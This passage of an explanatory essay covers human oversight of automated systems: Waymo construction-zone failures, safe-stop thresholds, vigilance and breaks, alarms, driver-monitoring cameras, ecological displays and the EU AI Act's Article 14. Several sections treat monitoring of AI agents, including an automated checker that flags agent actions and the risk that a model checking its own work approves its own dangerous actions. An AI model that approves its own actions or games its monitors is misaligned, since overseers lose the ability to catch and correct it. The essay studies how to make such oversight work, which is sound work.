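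The crash statistics omit most of these failures because nobody was hit in the closed lanes. The incident counts don't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes over the same distance. But human drivers rarely make the same mistake together, while seven Waymo cars did on one day. Cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way, so a flaw that seems rare across millions of miles can put many cars in one construction zone.

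After the ban, Waymo continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The specialists can easily recognise a closure, but they have much the same job as the operator in the Tempe crash, and on most trips they will have nothing to correct.

### Full automation with a safe stop

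One alternative is to remove the overseer and have the machine stop when it can't continue safely. This works best where stopping is quick and does little harm. The chemical plant can shut down at some expense, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A car can often pull over, though a stationary car in a freeway lane is a hazard. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

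A machine should stop when the chance that continuing will cause an accident, multiplied by the loss from the accident, is greater than the cost of stopping. If an overheated tank would cost $1 million and a shutdown costs $20,000, the plant should shut down once the chance of an accident is above 1 in 50. If a shutdown costs $200,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 5.

But the machine has to estimate p, and its estimates are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations. Waymo's cars drove through the cones because their software didn't treat the closure as a reason to stop. Waymo reported a similar problem with floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road in April 2026. Because of a defect, cars could slow down for such water without stopping.

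A simple, separate trigger makes a safe stop more dependable. At the plant, a thermometer connected directly to a shut-off valve stops the flow of chemicals even if the main computer has misdiagnosed the fault. No single measurement identifies every closed road, so a car's safe stop must rely on much more complicated software. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, argues that regulators should test whether a robotaxi detects situations outside its normal range and then takes a safe default action. It also calls for clear limits on what remote helpers can authorise.

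Remote helpers can free a stopped car, but they may be too slow to stop a moving one. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new state rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow officials to have a company's cars directed out of an area within two minutes. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and two miles in two minutes.

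### Shared work

Sharing the work makes sense when a person knows something the machine doesn't, has time to use that knowledge, and takes part often enough to follow what is happening. Cummings reports an experiment in which one person directed several robots in a search. Letting the person coach the automated planner improved results by up to 50 per cent compared with letting the planner work without help.

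People may also monitor automation better when they do part of the task themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft while a computer found and identified targets. They responded faster in a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. Making that decision kept them involved in the mission. A programmer, by contrast, can approve hundreds of an agent's harmless commands without following its work.

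Giving people more to do slows the system down and adds their own mistakes. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, a designer who does this should expect somewhat worse routine performance but better recovery from failures. That trade is good if failures are disastrous and an attentive person can correct them, but poor for emergency braking, where the person can't respond in time.

### Human judgement on selected cases

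In a third arrangement, a machine does the monitoring and refers doubtful cases to a person. This suits work with many similar decisions, where most are harmless and they can wait for an answer.

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a person needs a minute to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours. If an automated checker flags 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the reviewer gets about 109 cases, which take her less than two hours. About one case in 12 is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 among all the actions, so she has more reason to expect a problem and is less likely to miss one.

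A reviewer who sees only the actions that the checker flags won't see the dangerous ones it missed. She could examine a random 100 of the unflagged actions each day, but she would find a missed one only about once in 100 days. This arrangement therefore needs a checker that misses very little, or actions that people can undo. It also works better if the checker tends to make different mistakes from the agent, because a model that does both jobs may approve its own.

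A designer can combine these arrangements in one system. At the chemical plant, the computer would keep controlling the valve, and a second program would compare the valve's position with its normal one. In the original fault, the valve opened from 50 to 90 per cent in an hour. If the second program alerted the operator at 60 per cent, she would have an hour to find the cause before the valve was fully open. The computer could list possible causes and suggest tests, and she would decide which to try. If she was still looking when the tank began to overheat, the separate thermometer would shut off the chemicals.

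## Measures that help people monitor, and the legal duty to oversee

A chemical plant will usually still have a night operator even if it has a separate shut-off and a program that monitors the valve. Her employer can help her monitor the plant in several ways, but each addresses a particular failure. A break may restore her attention, but it won't help her understand what a drifting valve means.

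### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are meant to prevent the vigilance decrement. The clearest evidence for them is still Mackworth's clock test, in which men who alternated half-hours of watching and rest performed about as well at the end of the session as at the start. European aviation security rules apply the same idea to cabin baggage screeners, who should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes when bags arrive without a pause, and then do something else for at least 10.

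A short break does little for someone who needs sleep. In a 1994 NASA study, long-haul pilots took turns napping in their seats for up to 40 minutes while their colleagues flew. They slept for about 26 minutes on average and afterwards responded faster than pilots who had not napped. But people are often groggy when they wake, so an employer can't count on a napping operator in an emergency.

Rotation also has a drawback, because the person who takes over doesn't know what has been happening. If two operators swap every half-hour and each needs ten minutes to catch up, the person watching is poorly informed a third of the time. If they swap every two hours, this falls to a twelfth, but their attention has longer to decline.

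A slow fault can also go unnoticed across a change of watch. An operator who starts her half-hour watch when the cooling valve has already drifted to 70 per cent may think that is its normal position. A graph of the past few hours would help her more than a current reading alone.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, training them to recognise fatigue, and finding ways to preserve their skills. The advice is sensible, but they don't measure its effects. Rotation may not help a programmer who has learned to press "allow" without reading, because she will still have the habit after a break. A new overseer might read more carefully, but she won't have seen the agent's earlier steps.

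### Practice at manual work

Going back to manual work from time to time could reduce complacency and keep skills from fading. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested its effect on complacency in 1996. As in the 1993 experiment, people flew a simulated aircraft while a computer handled the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the computer's failures. Some then did the gauge task by hand for ten minutes before the computer resumed it. These people detected significantly more failures afterwards. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

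For skills, the evidence is mostly indirect. Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that how well airline pilots flew by hand was related to how much they had recently done so. This could be because practice preserves skill, or because skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

Regulators require some practice anyway. To carry passengers, American pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but this does not ensure much practice at flying by hand between take-off and landing, when the autopilot usually flies. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to use simulators to train pilots in two skills that the crew of Air France 447 needed: recovering from a full stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

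Rehearsal can be too predictable. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies they had practised in training. The pilots responded well when an emergency arose as it did in training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Because a pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall doesn't have to recognise it, trainers should vary the faults and their timing, and include some faults that no procedure covers.

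Practising on a real plant is risky, because the operator will probably control it less well than the computer does. An hour of manual control each week makes the plant safer only if it prevents more accidents in the other 167 hours than it causes in that one. Practising on a simulator avoids this risk, but it doesn't show the operator the current state of the real plant.

### Planted test signals

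Airports use software called threat image projection to help screeners notice rare targets. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows a message that it was a test and removes the picture so that she can check the bag itself. The software also alerts her if she misses it. She therefore sees targets more often and finds out how well she is doing, and her employer can measure detection rates.

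The best evidence for the idea comes from the laboratory. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining worked when targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. After targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, people remained more willing to report a target. They were no better at telling whether one was present, so an airport that uses this method should expect more false alarms.

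The detection rates are less precise than they look. If a screener gets 50 test images in a month and finds 40, her rate is 80 per cent, but chance alone could move it by about 11 percentage points either way. If a manager ranks screeners on one month's results, the differences in rank will often be due to chance.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images by flaws in the pictures, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real weapons. If one bag in 100 contains a test image and one in a million contains a bomb, screeners see 10,000 tests for every bomb, and they could easily come to assume that anything suspicious is a test. To guard against this, the software reveals that an image is a test only after the screener has reported it.

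Testing the night operator this way would be riskier. An artificial valve reading could hide a real fault, or she might respond to it by shutting down a healthy plant. The software would have to restore the real reading as soon as she responded, and stop her commands from reaching the plant until then.

Approval prompts are safer to test, because a company can display a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether users would learn from feedback on such tests, since each tester saw only one dangerous command.

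### Alarms

With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to keep watching for the fault. But when faults are rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a computer checks a cooling system 10,000 times, and the system is faulty on one of those checks. The alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of the checks when the system is normal. The table shows the average results.

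| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| No fault | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| Total | 100.98 | 9,899.02 | 10,000 |

Only 0.99 of the 100.98 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, h the share of faults that set off the alarm, and f the share of normal cases that do, then:

chance that an alarm is real = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

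The operator should still respond, because the alarm has raised the chance of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If an overheated tank would cost $1 million and she can prevent it, each response saves about $9,800 on average, far more than half an hour of her time costs.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If only 1 alarm in 100 is true, an operator who did the same would ignore 99 in 100 and miss nearly all the true ones, because she can't tell them from the false ones.

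Hospital monitors can produce large numbers of false alarms. A 2014 study by Barbara Drew and her colleagues found that monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89 per cent of them false.

An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm will then miss more faults. For half of the cooling alarm's warnings to be correct while it still catches 99 per cent of faults, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Two alarms with the original error rates would together catch 98 per cent of faults, with about half of their warnings correct, if their errors were independent and a warning sounded only when both were triggered. If they shared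 a faulty sensor, though, both would probably be wrong at the same time.

Alarms can also encourage errors of omission, and they cover only the faults that designers foresaw. One serious fault can set off too many alarms at once, as at Three Mile Island.

### Cameras that watch drivers' eyes

Many cars that can steer themselves now use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and warn her if she looks away from the road for too long. These warnings reduce distraction, but a driver can look at a hazard without preparing to act.

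In an experiment published in 2018, Trent Victor and his colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path, and 21 people crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Some had expected the car to deal with it. The reminders had improved the visible signs of attention but hadn't corrected that expectation.

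The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, has since examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Both cars had cameras that monitored the driver.

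In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and between and after these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His looks at the road were too short for him to take in much, but each one reset the timer for the next warning.

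Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, uses a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after she looks away for three seconds, compared with five in the Ford. It must also warn her if she looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and the count resets only after she looks at the road for a full two seconds.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The European standard would therefore have required a warning at least four seconds before impact, unless he looked at the road for two seconds at some point. That warning might have saved the Honda driver. But the Ford had already warned its driver twice in those 30 seconds, the second time eight seconds before impact, and he went back to looking at the screen.

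The other crash, in Philadelphia on March 3, 2024, killed two people. The camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds, but a photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in the same type of car. When he looked at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

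Better monitoring might not have prevented this crash either. The driver was impaired by alcohol or drugs and was going about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone. Two crashes also can't show how many others the cameras have prevented.

The NTSB nevertheless wants American regulators to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. Since July 2026, the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles.

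Drivers can learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying more attention. Ian Reagan and his colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They received 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, mostly because the car hadn't detected enough pressure on the wheel. The drivers learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated, but they did not learn to avoid the first warning. A camera is harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor, but the phone in Philadelphia shows that it can miss things too.

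### A second observer

A second observer can catch failures that the first one misses. If each misses 30 per cent of failures, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 9 per cent.

Two people at the same plant rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose that 20 per cent of failures don't appear on the screen, and that each operator misses one in eight of the rest. Each operator then misses 30 per cent of all failures, and both miss about 21 per cent, because neither can see the 20 per cent that the screen doesn't show. The plant would do better to give the second operator different instruments.

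Some of the best evidence for using a second observer comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Taylor and Potts combined studies of this practice in 2008 and found that when a further opinion settled disagreements, two readers detected more cancers than one and recalled fewer women for more tests.

Watching automation together seems to help less. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were about as likely as individuals to follow a computer's wrong advice or miss something it did not flag. In a 2018 experiment by Dietlind Cymek, people checked an automated system less when they knew someone else was checking it too. An operator who shares a screen on which little happens can easily assume that her colleague is watching it, whereas a radiologist who reads a whole mammogram has a task of her own.

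An employer can reduce this problem by having the observers record their judgements separately before comparing them. This takes time, so it suits diagnosing a patient better than stopping a car that is about to hit an obstacle.

### Ecological interface design

Most displays show what their designers think operators will need to handle a list of possible faults. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), Kim Vicente, an engineer, and Jens Rasmussen pointed out that this can't prepare operators for a fault that isn't on the list. They divided events into those that operators meet often, those unfamiliar to operators but foreseen by designers, and those that nobody foresaw. They argued that unforeseen events cause most life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

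Their alternative starts from the relationships that hold when the plant works properly. For instance, water that enters a pipe must come out, and heat must leave the tank as fast as the reaction makes it. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, even if no designer imagined it. If the display shows the relationships, the operator can see that something is wrong and begin to work out where.

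The display should support all three kinds of performance without demanding more thought than the task needs:

- For skill-based work, the operator acts directly on what she sees, for example by dragging the valve's symbol open.
- For rule-based work, each cue always corresponds to the same condition in the plant, so a rule that relies on it doesn't fail unexpectedly.
- For knowledge-based work, the display shows the plant's purpose, its flows of material and energy, its main functions and its physical parts, so that she doesn't have to hold the whole mental model in her head.

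Suppose the cooling pipe normally carries 100 litres a minute when the valve is half open, and 180 when it is 90 per cent open. An ecological display could plot flow against valve position, with a line showing the normal relationship. If the reaction runs hot, the computer opens the valve, more water flows, and the plotted point moves up the line. If the pump is failing, the valve opens to 90 per cent but the flow stays near 100, so the point falls below the line. The operator can tell the two faults apart at a glance, although the temperature is 80 degrees in both cases.

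She still can't tell whether the pump is failing, the pipe is blocked or the valve sensor is wrong, since each could move the point off the line. A pressure gauge at the pump's outlet would help, because the pressure would be low if the pump was failing, high if the pipe was blocked further along, and normal if only the valve sensor was wrong.

Catherine Burns and her colleagues tested ecological displays with professional nuclear operators in a simulator in 2008. As the theory predicts, the displays improved the operators' awareness of the situation in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, although better awareness doesn't guarantee a better response. The displays gave no clear advantage in scenarios that procedures covered.

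These displays take a lot of analysis to design, and they may need sensors that a plant doesn't have, such as the coolant gauge that Three Mile Island lacked. They also can't help an operator who isn't looking at them. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that a complex plant needs complex control, so a display can't make every fault easy to understand.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Employers may adopt these measures voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, which use them.

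Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

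- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before the deployer acts on it, so having a second observer present is not enough. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

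The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An employer who tells an operator to watch a system but punishes her for stopping it has probably not given her the necessary authority.

The Act names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, given Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how courts could enforce oversight, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI, though they might have made more errors without AI.

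Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation of July 8, 2026. It now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

If a system is already in use on the relevant date, the rules generally apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

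The amendment also rewrote the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company could therefore fulfil that duty by offering a course, without checking whether the people who took it can oversee an AI system.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some emphasised the discretion of the person in charge, and others required "meaningful" human input. He argues that the policies all assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the evidence contradicts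 this.

Some of his evidence concerns people who trust algorithms too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which led to more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Giving someone the power to override a system can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

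Explanations didn't reliably help. In several studies that Green cites, people trusted an algorithm more when it came with an explanation, even if its advice was wrong.

If oversight doesn't work, a law that requires it can make matters worse by persuading people that a flawed system is safe. Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but a judge's discretion could not make the score more accurate. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it can change some sentences, in which case its accuracy matters.

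Oversight can also shift blame onto the people doing the overseeing. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. Green accepts that the officers should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce software with known weaknesses. Likewise, only the operator faced criminal charges after the Tempe crash.

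Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight to be effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to avoid that restriction by having someone rubber-stamp each decision, but that would not satisfy Article 14. The paper concedes that a threshold is hard to set because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Until someone sets one, a company could claim that almost any arrangement is effective.

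### Testing oversight before relying on it

The best reply to Green's objection is one he proposes himself: test whether people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. Developers would test the system first with ordinary people in a laboratory, then with the professionals who will use it, and would keep monitoring it once it is in use. A government agency would have to publish its evidence and get public approval before adopting the system.

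A company could instead try to use a checklist to show compliance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give examples of possible items, such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Such a checklist is easy to complete, but Uber's operator in Tempe could have met all of these criteria. To find out whether oversight works, Langer et al. suggest watching overseers do the job for a set time and recording whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

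The test should depend on what the overseer is there to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In what the paper calls synergy, she relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, so the two together may do better than either could alone.

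When automation hands control to a person, researchers should measure how long people take to reach a safe state, not just how long they take to touch the controls. They should compare the slowest times with the time available.

To measure error detection, researchers need the share of bad outputs that people catch and the share of good ones that they wrongly reject. The second figure can determine whether oversight is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 95 cases in 100 correctly, and a doctor corrects four of its five errors but also overrules six correct diagnoses. She has caught 80 per cent of the errors, but only 93 of the final diagnoses are correct, so patients would have been better off with the system alone. To detect this, researchers have to compare the results of the doctor and the system working together with the results of each working alone.

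The test should also reproduce the conditions that make monitoring hard, especially long, uneventful watches and very few failures. Because each overseer sees so few failures, researchers need many overseers. If 200 overseers each face one surprise failure and half of them catch it, the measured detection rate is accurate to within about seven percentage points. Anthropic's experiment used this design.

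Harmful interventions are even harder to measure. In the first section's example of very reliable automation, the operator made the plant safer only if she caused an accident on fewer than about one night in 20,000. To be 95 per cent confident of this from observation alone, researchers would need about 60,000 nights without such an accident, or 164 years of one operator's work. They would instead have to rely on simulations, or estimate how often she intervenes by mistake and how often those mistakes would cause an accident.

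Langer and colleagues warn that tests like these take money and expertise that small companies may not have, and that the results may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the AI system or the staff change. They suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. This would save money, but the regulator would have to avoid assuming that a completed checklist gives a clear answer.

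For some systems, researchers have no agreed correct answer to test people against. They can plant a wrong diagnosis and see whether a doctor notices it, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Researchers would have to state which definition their test used.

Testing also can't answer Green's objection that some systems would be unjust even if they worked perfectly. If a city shouldn't use facial recognition to watch its residents at all, an operator who corrects every false match only makes the surveillance easier to defend. Green would ban such uses. For other systems, he would require the agency to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions before making it part of those decisions.
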